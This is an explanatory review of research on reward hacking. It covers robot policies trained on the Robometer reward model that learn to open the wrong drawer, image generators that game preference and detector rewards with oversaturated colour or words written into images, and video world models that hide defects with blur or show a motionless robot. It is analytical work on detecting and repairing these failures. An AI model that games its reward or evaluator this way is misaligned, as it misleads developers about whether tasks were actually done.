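All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The control's 1.6-point change was well within the margin of error, so in effect it raised only success. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs of each kind and found the same pattern.

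The published recipe combines a progress score with a small penalty for each step, and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer experiments, this test stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also stopped those failures sooner on average than the successes, so they accumulated a smaller step penalty.

Robometer training mostly taught the robot to open a drawer, but often the wrong one. This is clearest in runs from a second initial policy, where the researchers compared each test attempt before and after training. Among attempts that had failed for a reason other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 95 attempts switched between success and wrong-object failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other, so the policy was not giving up successes for wrong-object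 failures.

The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka robot arm without further training. They ran 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The gap is fairly well established for this task, but its size is uncertain.

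### Why the reward model looked accurate

A developer might have checked Robometer first by testing how well it separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC looked good at 0.850, but between successes and wrong-object failures it was only 0.539, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing.

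The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the others with an AUROC of 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Wrong-object failures get only 17% of the weight in the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

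Luo and colleagues also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.747) than videos of it opening the top one (0.602). Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B failed the same test.

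These results can be reconciled with the strong correlation (0.83) that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it. Lee and colleagues measured only success, and they compared versions of their reward model from different stages of training, which probably differed a lot in general quality. Accuracy can therefore still help to identify a reward model that is too poor to train with.

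### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues used the rule, derived earlier from the exponential tilt, that weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if its mean score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. Applying the rule requires only attempts by the initial policy, which the developer labels by outcome and scores with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than competing outcomes, the rule predicts that training will make them more common.

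On the drawer task, Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures was 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but nearly twice the 0.32 for all attempts. The average for all attempts is the relevant comparison because a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt.

The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Here the initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Training could therefore change which position it preferred much more easily than which colour, so stacking the wrong cube competed with stacking the right one.

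Robometer also favoured one of the positions. With a decoy of nearly the same red, its mean scores for completed stacks were:

| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cube | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. When the correct cube was in the first position and the decoy in the second, the wrong stack scored higher (0.67 against 0.55), and the check predicted more wrong stacks. When the cubes were swapped, the correct stack scored higher (0.73 against 0.52), and the check predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

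Training confirmed both predictions. In the first arrangement, training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while control runs rewarded for true success eliminated them. In the second, training with Robometer also eliminated wrong stacks, and the policy reached 88% success. The same flawed reward and optimiser produced either a severe failure or a very good policy, depending on the cubes' positions.

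The table lists all nine studies. The comparison score is the average over all attempts for the drawer task and over correct stacks for stacking. The re-rendered reward is a repair that puts wrongly moved objects back before scoring.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
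| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, correct cube first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, correct cube second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
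| Stacking, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were right, counting the rise from 14% to 16% as no increase because the control runs showed the same change. Luo and colleagues made the first two predictions in the table after training and the other seven before it.

This is a good record, though nine successes on two tasks are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests. The check also depends on knowing which behaviours compete with each other. In the arrangement with the correct cube second, wrong stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the drawer version of the check would have wrongly predicted an increase. The researchers avoided this error because they had studied how the policy chose its cubes, and they fixed their predictions before training. A developer with a new task would have to do similar work.

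The developer also has to know which failure to look for. Someone who labels attempts only as successes or failures cannot run the check and will probably miss the problem. But the check takes little work compared with training. It used between 120 and 512 attempts, and a person could label that many from a real robot by watching the videos.

### Changing the reward at the same pressure

The control runs changed only the reward, so the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures. The trained policies had also moved about equally far from the initial policy, with an average KL divergence of 2.46 per decision for Robometer and 2.33 for task completion, so stronger optimisation cannot explain the difference in failures.

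However, the control reward came directly from the simulator, so it lacked Robometer's other errors as well as the one being tested. Luo and colleagues' repair is a more precise test because it keeps Robometer and removes one source of error.

After each attempt, the researchers restored the simulator to the moments shown in the eight video frames. They put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score them. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, for example, the new frames showed that drawer in its initial position, and little seemed to have happened. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

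With this re-rendered reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, almost the same as in the control runs. The stacking arrangement that had produced 69% wrong stacks with Robometer now produced none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores.

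The researchers also rendered the frames a second time without putting anything back. Wrong-object failures increased again on both tasks, so the second rendering alone did not cause the improvement.

They also tried a simpler rule that set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

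Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore every object and somebody to specify which objects the instruction names. It also wouldn't help with errors about the correct object. For example, if a toy is hovering above a towel, re-rendering would leave it there because the instruction names the toy.

Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of gentler optimisation by testing policies at several points during training. These runs started from the second initial policy, which already had some training with both RoboReward and Robometer. The runs in the last row multiply Robometer's score by that of a verifier, a small classifier trained on simulator labels.

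| Reward and training iteration | KL per decision | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Robometer, 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer, 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Robometer, 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer × verifier, 40 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose from the first checkpoint, so no stopping point would have increased success without also increasing these failures. Stopping at iteration 20 would have avoided about half of the extra failures but lost nearly two thirds of the gain in success. Changing the reward worked much better, even though the policy moved slightly further from its starting point.

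Optimisation still affected how bad the result was. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the diffusion policy fixed and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In two drawer runs, the selector concentrated on the sequences with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This looks like ordinary overoptimisation, although the selector is a different kind of policy, so optimisation pressure isn't the only difference from the main experiments.

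When the reward was true task completion, the same selectors succeeded 54 and 58 times out of 64, so this method could learn the task well.

The main experiments in *CriticHack* cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs for each reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a real robot. The paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. It provides strong evidence about one kind of error under one kind of training, but we don't know how common such errors are across robot tasks. In the selector experiments, the researchers tried two reward models on both tasks, and wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 runs. This suggests that the problem doesn't appear everywhere.

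### Do robot reward models need more failures?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot reward models are over-optimistic because their training data contain too few failures. Failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers often discard them because policies that learn by imitation need good examples. The paper calls on laboratories and companies to keep and publish their failure data.

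Its main experiment compares three reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. For pairs of attempts at the same task, the models agreed with the human ranking 72 to 77% of the time when the robot only had to pick up and place an object. Agreement fell to 52 to 62% when the robot had to use a tool, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that the models are inaccurate on harder tasks. A ranking test cannot show that they are over-optimistic, because a model that is far too strict could rank attempts just as badly. The evidence for over-optimism comes from individual videos. In one, a robot pours nuts partly outside a plate, and the scores from two of the models keep rising as the nuts spill.

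Other studies give the claim mixed support. Gumbsch and colleagues found many false positives and no missed successes on the can task before they changed the instruction, which fits the claim. But on other tasks the same model also missed successes, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did with the open drawer.

Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failure help a reward model by adding them to the prompt of GPT-5, used with a prompting method called GVL. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Videos of real failures improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks but did not help on the hardest ones. When the prompt also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt, agreement improved by about 10%, even for pouring and tool use.

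These results show that a video of a failure can be more useful than a description of one. They are weaker evidence that a lack of failure examples caused the errors. The researchers didn't retrain a reward model or report a comparison with adding the same number of successful videos. The moment-by-moment scores also contained extra human information, because the researchers generated several sets with GPT-5 and kept one that agreed with a human preference. They also didn't train a robot with the improved rewards.

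Lee and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they retrained their 4-billion-parameter model on different data. The table shows the model's average error on the five-point scale. Their real robot attempts come from RoboArena, which is one part of the full benchmark.

| Training data | Full benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
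| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures reduced the error on the full benchmark by more than 40%. But most of that benchmark was made by the same process of changing instructions and shortening videos, so the model was partly tested on the kind of examples it had trained on. On RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and failures, the artificial failures made no meaningful difference. The training data already contained RoboArena failures in all three cases, so the result suggests that artificial failures add little once real failures of the right kind are available. It doesn't show that training on failures is useless for RoboArena.

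The drawer experiments also show that including failures in the training data is not enough. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward-8B on thousands of videos paired with the wrong instruction to make it more sensitive to instructions, but it still gave almost the same score whichever drawer the robot opened. Luo and colleagues recommend more specific examples, in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

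Their verifier is probably the best evidence for the value of failure data. It was a simple classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, 293 of them failures. Many of these attempts came from policies that had already trained against a learned reward, so they showed the kind of behaviour the verifier would later judge. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Policies trained on the verifier alone gained 15.8 points of success with no increase in wrong-object failures.

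A few hundred relevant failures were therefore enough for one task. A general-purpose reward model might not improve as much, since the verifier was a separate model that only had to recognise success with one drawer.

Tian and colleagues also consider the objection that the real problem is missing information, because video doesn't record touch or force. They reply that people can judge these attempts correctly from the same videos. That is a good answer for the spilled nuts and wrong drawers, but not for the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp, which the human evaluators also misjudged. More videos from that camera wouldn't have helped, because the evaluators would have labelled the failures as successes.

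## How do image generators exploit learned rewards?

Image generators exploit learned rewards, often in ways that a person would notice at once, such as garish colours or duplicated limbs. They do this even though the reward model scores the same picture that the user will see, whereas a reward model for a robot scores a video that is only evidence of what the robot did.

### How reinforcement learning trains an image generator

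A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. Flow-matching models work in a similar way. An autoregressive model builds the image from small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on those before it, much as a language model writes text. Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step or token as an action, and the reward model usually scores only the finished image.

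Many recent projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that began with language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey its use for images, video and sound. The generator produces a group of images for the same prompt, and each image receives an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

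Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the overall scale of the score differences doesn't matter. Four images that score 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Tiny and possibly meaningless differences can therefore affect training as strongly as large ones. *GARDO* (2025) credits pairwise rewards with avoiding this problem. If all four images get the same score, the reward from that group doesn't change the policy.

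Most of the rewards are of three kinds. Human-preference scores, such as HPS (Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward, come from models trained on people's choices between images. Object detectors, such as Grounding DINO (GDino), check whether the objects named in the prompt appear in the picture. Multimodal judges are vision-language models that rate how well the picture matches the prompt.

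If a reward model can read text, an image generator can exploit it by writing words into the picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the DDPO method, used a multimodal model to reward a generator for drawing the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead. One image showed eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

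### What Janus-Pro learned from each reward

The most systematic comparison of rewards is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026). They trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards: HPS, GDino, HPS plus GDino, or ORM, a multimodal judge fine-tuned to assess whether an image matches its prompt. They also scored the images with reward models that were not used in training.

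Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well. In the smaller model, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on GDino or ORM improved detection and matching scores but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. PickScore and two other general measures did not rise consistently under any reward.

Training with the HPS reward produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. GDino and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested object, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours still looked unrealistic.

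HPS seems to have much the same effect on other generators. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used a quite different method to train the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS, and its images became more colourful and less photorealistic. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, trained a flow-matching model on HPS and saw more fine detail and stronger light and shadow effects. The generator and the training method differed each time, so the common shift in style probably comes from the reward.

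Hong and colleagues found that the images produced under each of the four rewards contained distorted structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

### Do the rewards notice broken objects?

To find out why these distortions persisted, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A reward model earned one point for scoring the intact image higher and half a point for a tie.

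| Reward model | Intact image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
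| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

If a coin toss decided each pair, the intact image would usually win between about 87 and 115 times. HPS and DeQA fall within that range. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA fall below it, so they more often gave the flawed image the higher score.

GDino and ORM fail differently, giving the two images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. But when GDino scored them differently, it gave the intact image the higher score in 46 of 59 pairs. The ties illustrate what Wang and colleagues mean by compression, since a detector classes both an intact racket and a warped one as rackets.

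Under the exponential tilt, flawed images become more common relative to intact ones if the reward scores them higher, but not if the two tie. An artifact can also spread under a detector if it comes with something the detector rewards. Training on GDino and ORM often produced duplicated objects, perhaps because two cows are easier to detect than one, but Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

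### Adding a penalty for artifacts

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is their remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether an image contains artifacts, and its score is

P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The researchers used about 200 labelled images and an automatic search to improve the question put to this model, much as Demo2Reward rewrites the instruction for a robot's reward model. They did not retrain the model itself. The search began with a single vague question about unrealistic artifacts. One of the resulting prompts lists things to check, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style.

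For one pair of images, the prompt asked for shoes with rubber soles and a wooden chair. HPS scored the flawed image slightly higher than the intact one (0.336 against 0.329), and GDino and ORM scored them equally, but ArtifactReward gave the intact image 0.75 and the flawed one 0.27. ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 may be overstated, though, because the paper doesn't state whether the test pairs include images used in the search.

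The training results are better evidence. Hong and colleagues repeated each run with ArtifactReward added and measured realism on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the images. They also included T2I-R1, an existing method that combines several rewards.

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
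| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in all ten comparisons. It usually lowered the aesthetic score when HPS was part of the reward. For example, the score of the smaller model trained on HPS fell from 0.612 to 0.547. We would expect this drop if some of the original score came from exaggerated colour. In an independent evaluation, EvalAlign, a model fine-tuned on human annotations, also rated faithfulness higher in every run with ArtifactReward.

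### Is the shared blind spot a structural error?

These results favour the structural explanation. HPS learned from people's choices between images, GDino learned to locate objects, and ORM learned to match images with prompts, yet none of them reliably penalises distorted objects. If too little data were the main problem, we would expect such different models to make different mistakes. More detection data would probably not help GDino much, because it can find a racket without checking whether the frame is straight.

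HPS is a less clear case. People presumably prefer intact objects, so their choices should contain some information about artifacts. More comparisons between intact and flawed images might train HPS to detect artifacts, though it is debatable whether that counts as more data of the same kind.

The ArtifactReward experiment comes close to the test that early studies of overoptimisation lacked, since it adds a missing criterion to the reward and repeats the run. But adding a second reward also dilutes the first. HPS plus GDino gave the smaller model more realistic images than either reward alone, so dilution may explain part of the gain from ArtifactReward. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because adding ArtifactReward to HPS improved realism about four times as much as adding GDino did. Hong and colleagues do not compare the runs at equal KL divergence, so the optimisation pressure may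 have differed.

The table also shows that training on HPS alone raised the smaller model's realism from 0.355 to 0.4515, and its images matched their prompts better on WISE. If WISE stands in for the true reward, this run doesn't meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires the true reward to fall. The larger model's run does meet it, because HPS training lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.4745 and slightly worsened the match with prompts, although the aesthetic score rose.

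Perhaps the smaller model's images were poor enough that almost any move towards what people like improved them, while the larger model's had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Both results would then fit the familiar pattern in which the true reward rises and then falls, with the two models starting at different points. But two model sizes are too few to confirm this, and WISE gives only one value per run, so it can't show whether realism rose and later fell.

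Hong and colleagues describe the distorted structures as a universal form of reward hacking, which may be an overstatement. During training with the existing rewards, the ArtifactReward score did not rise meaningfully, and EvalAlign's faithfulness score stayed within 0.04 of the initial model's. Training therefore failed to remove the distortions, but there is little evidence in these figures that it made them much more common. Oversaturated colours raise the proxy reward at the expense of realism, whereas some of the extra limbs may be faults of the initial model that no reward corrected.

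### Losing variety with an accurate reward

Clark and colleagues trained a generator to draw 45 common animals and found that its images improved at first, then became nearly identical. They call this reward hacking and blame deficiencies in the reward. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that imperfect rewards are only part of the cause, because the training objective itself narrows the range of outputs.

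As β approaches zero, the exponential tilt moves all the probability to the highest-scoring image, even if the reward is accurate.

Suppose a generator has 100 equally likely images for a prompt. All are good, and an accurate reward gives one image 0.90 and the others 0.89. At β = 0.1, the best image's share rises only from 1% to 1.1%. At β = 0.01 it is 2.7%, and at β = 0.001 it is over 99%. The average reward has risen by less than 0.01, but someone who asks for four pictures will almost certainly get the same one four times.

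Image generators can lose variety because the objective adds up the scores of individual images. A policy that mixes several images earns the average of their scores, which can't exceed the score of the best one, so variety has no value in itself. The KL penalty preserves some variety, though *GARDO* points out that it often slows learning. Flow-GRPO, which brought GRPO to flow-matching models, uses the penalty and showed less reward hacking, but *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that it came without a formal analysis of the causes of reward hacking.

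The collapse to a single image depends on Liu and colleagues' stated assumption that exactly one image has the highest reward. If many images tie for the highest reward, the tilt keeps their initial proportions. In theory, then, a reward that gives 1 to every correct image and 0 to the rest would preserve the variety among correct images. The collapse comes from finely graded scores, which rank one good image above another.

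In practice, training can also lose variety because the policy learns only from images it currently generates. Once a kind of image becomes rare, it hardly ever appears in a group, so the reward and the KL penalty provide little signal to bring it back.

The proposed remedy, DRIFT, leaves outlying images out of each update, adds random variation to the prompt's numerical representation, and gives a bonus to images that differ from others in their group. At matched reward, DRIFT's images were between 4% and 81% more diverse than those of competing methods. The experiments used learned rewards such as PickScore, so they don't show how much variety would be lost with an accurate reward, and that part of the claim relies on the mathematics.

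Liu and colleagues also claim that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their own calculation, in which the bonus over a whole denoising run adds up to a multiple of the final image's diversity. Such a bonus makes diversity part of the goal. It has to change the optimum to encourage diversity, because whenever one image scores highest, the original optimal policy produces only that image.

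Loss of diversity is the clearest case in which the objective causes damage that correcting individual scores would not prevent. Variety is a property of a set of images, so a reward model that scores one image at a time can't measure it, however accurate it is. One could still call this a design error, since the developer wanted variety and the reward left it out.

### Does following the reward's gradient make hacking worse?

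Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and GRPO need only the reward model's score. They generate images and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Because a learned reward is usually a neural network, developers can also calculate how its score would change with each pixel. They can then work backwards through the denoising steps to calculate how the score would change with each weight of the generator.

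Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, uses this information to change the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score. They found that working back through only the last step or last few steps was faster and gave better results than going through all 50. An earlier method, ReFL, stops at a random point late in the process, predicts the finished image from there and follows the gradient of that prediction's score.

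By following the gradient, DRaFT raised a standard aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO. But the gradient may also point to changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Clark and colleagues produced such changes deliberately by rewarding the generator when an image classifier mistook its bears, dogs and mice for cats. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures.

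This shows that the gradient can lead to an exploit, but not that a policy-gradient method would have missed it. DDPO found the exploit of writing numbers in images using only reward scores, and Hong and colleagues saw the same saturated colours in reinforcement learning that Clark and colleagues saw with DRaFT. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that DRaFT and ReFL are more prone to reward hacking, but they report this as a hypothesis.

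A fair comparison has to match methods on reward, because a faster method reaches any given score, and any exploit that comes with it, after less training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, with AlignProp, which follows the reward's gradient as DRaFT and ReFL do. When images from both methods scored about 7 on the aesthetic scale, both sets showed the same kind of saturation in style, background and sunlight. The paper calls reinforcement learning relatively less susceptible to overoptimisation, but this comparison shows no obvious advantage for it and doesn't include DRaFT or ReFL.

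The same experiments give better evidence about the effect of the number of updates per batch. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with either 2 or 100 updates for each batch of generated images. With 100 updates, the generator learned faster but scored lower on other reward models at the same level of the reward it was trained on. The reward and the basic method were the same, so the way the generator reached a given score affected how well it did on the other models.

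TDPO also makes 100 updates but estimates a separate reward for every denoising step, and it did better than DDPO or AlignProp on the other reward models. Its developers argue that a single reward for the final image is poorly suited to a step-by-step process. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) similarly attributes reward hacking to giving every step the same reward.

All of these comparisons use other learned rewards in place of the true one. ImageReward, which Zhang and colleagues used this way, scored the intact image higher in only about two thirds of Hong and colleagues' pairs. A method that looks safe by this measure could still produce faults that none of the reward models detect.

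### Does noise from the sampler mislead the reward?

A flow-matching model normally turns its starting noise into an image without further randomness. Policy-gradient training needs random choices during generation so that it can make the successful ones more likely. Flow-GRPO and a related method, DanceGRPO, therefore add noise at each step during training, but Wang and Yu show that both add too much.

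Let t be the noise level, which falls from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image. A step of size Δt should leave a level of t − Δt. If σ is the strength of the fresh noise, the actual level is

√[(t − Δt)² + σ²Δt²/t + (σ²Δt/2t)²]

The two extra terms are always positive. With ten equal steps and DanceGRPO's default of σ = 0.3, the last step starts at t = 0.1 and should leave no noise, but the formula gives 0.105. The reward model then scores a visibly grainy image.

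Their alternative, Flow-CPS, mixes the noise predicted by the generator with fresh noise in amounts of (t − Δt)cos θ and (t − Δt)sin θ. The squares of these amounts always add up to (t − Δt)², so the level is correct whatever the angle θ, which sets how much of the noise is fresh. Wang and Yu trained several generators with the old and new samplers:

| Reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO | Flow-CPS |
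|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (FLUX.1-dev) | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| PickScore (FLUX.1-schnell) | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| HPS | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Accuracy of written text | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Object counts, colours and positions | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Flow-CPS also reached high scores sooner. But every number in the table is the proxy reward, so these results show more effective optimisation, not less reward hacking. Wang and Yu write that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better image, and that the optimised images often contain too much detail, which they regard as a way to hack the reward.

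Liu, He and Li say that Wang and Yu traced the root cause of reward hacking to the sampler, and suggest that reward models may mistake the noise for texture detail. Wang and Yu themselves claim only that noisy images receive inaccurate scores and rankings. They could have tested whether the errors favour noise by scoring the same images with and without it, but they did not. Even if the errors do favour noise, this can't fully explain the reward hacking, because generators trained with the clean sampler still learned to add excessive detail.

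## How do video models of robot tasks exploit learned rewards?

An embodied world model takes a starting image and an instruction, such as putting a can in a basket, and generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. Developers can use these videos instead of a simulator to plan a robot's actions or train its controller. Errors in the videos can mislead the controller, so developers try to reduce them by training the video model with reinforcement learning. The policy is therefore the video model, not the robot it depicts.

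Success in these generated videos can't be measured directly. In the drawer experiments, a simulator recorded how far each drawer had opened, but a generated video has no underlying drawer to measure. Comparing the video with a recording of a real robot isn't a reliable test either, because a robot can complete the same task in many ways. The reward model therefore has to score success from the video alone, and the policy generates every pixel of it. A real robot can mislead the reward model by blocking the camera, and a video model can also do so by blurring the object or showing it passing through the gripper.

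Mazes are an exception, because a program can check the path. *Wan-R1* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL scored the generated maze videos instead, the policy learned to show smooth, purposeful movement along plausible but wrong paths, which received high scores. An exact test can also be incomplete. When the reward checked only whether the path reached the goal, the policy took needlessly long routes.

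### Four patterns under general video rewards

Li and colleagues trained embodied world models with DanceGRPO against two general-purpose reward models. VideoAlign scores visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the text. UnifiedReward-Flex scores alignment with the instruction, physics and style. They found four recurring patterns in the resulting videos and gave an example of each.

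| Pattern | Requested task | Highlighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides defects | Move two cans to opposite sides of a tray | Visual quality, 0.79 out of 1 |
| The robot barely moves | Grasp a sofa cushion | Alignment, 2.76 out of 5 |
| The background loses detail | Move a green block towards a tray in a workshop | Visual quality, 0.80 out of 1 |
| The video breaks physical laws | Open a cardboard tissue box | Physics, 3.0 out of 5 |

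The second and third patterns make the video easier to generate, since a still robot or an empty room leaves less to get wrong.

Two of these scores are near the middle of their scale, and UnifiedReward-Flex gave the tissue-box video only 1 out of 5 for alignment. GRPO compares each video with others for the same prompt, so a score of 2.76 reinforces a video of a nearly motionless robot only if the other videos average less. Li and colleagues don't report the other videos' scores.

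They also report that the proxy rewards stayed within a narrow range during training while the videos hardly improved. They attribute this to widespread reward hacking, but hacking should raise the proxy reward, and it rose little. They don't report how common the four patterns were before training. Some may be faults of the initial models that the rewards failed to correct, like some of the extra limbs in Hong and colleagues' images.

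### Four faults in the design

Li and colleagues blame four faults in existing rewards:

- Metrics based on object detectors recognise objects and compare trajectories or pixels, but cannot tell whether an interaction makes physical sense.
- Vision-language models fine-tuned for one domain transfer poorly to others.
- Many rewards leave out criteria such as physical plausibility and task completion.
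- Fixed rules for combining scores cannot change priorities when a video fails at something basic.

Most of these errors are structural, but poor transfer seems to come more from a lack of relevant data, which more robot videos might fix. General video rewards also transfer poorly to other specialised fields. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), they miss criteria that matter in anime, such as keeping a character consistent.

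### Looking for evidence before scoring

Their replacement, Reward as an Agent, uses a general vision-language model to judge videos in several stages. The June 2026 version checked visual quality, instruction following, task completion and physical plausibility in that order, and a video had to pass each stage to reach the next. The researchers developed it over more than 20 rounds of training. In each round, they checked several hundred videos by hand and fixed the reward's mistakes. On 100 generated videos, the reward agreed with human labels 91% of the time overall, 87% on task completion and 82% on physical plausibility.

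The October revision separates observation from judgement:

1. The model describes the video without seeing the instruction.
2. It turns the instruction into a list of requirements, which then stay fixed.
3. It compares the two, and inspects unclear moments using more frames and enlarged sections.
4. Two tools add evidence. CoTracker3 follows points across frames, and WMReward measures how much the video differs from another world model's predictions.
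5. The model reviews its judgement and checks that each piece of evidence bears on the right requirement.

The first step addresses an error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The instruction was to pull a drawer, and the model's description included the pull even though the drawer was closed.

The system then combines its task, physical and visual assessments into a diagnostic score D. The final reward is

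- 0 if the task has clearly failed, or if the video is too unclear to verify something essential
- D otherwise

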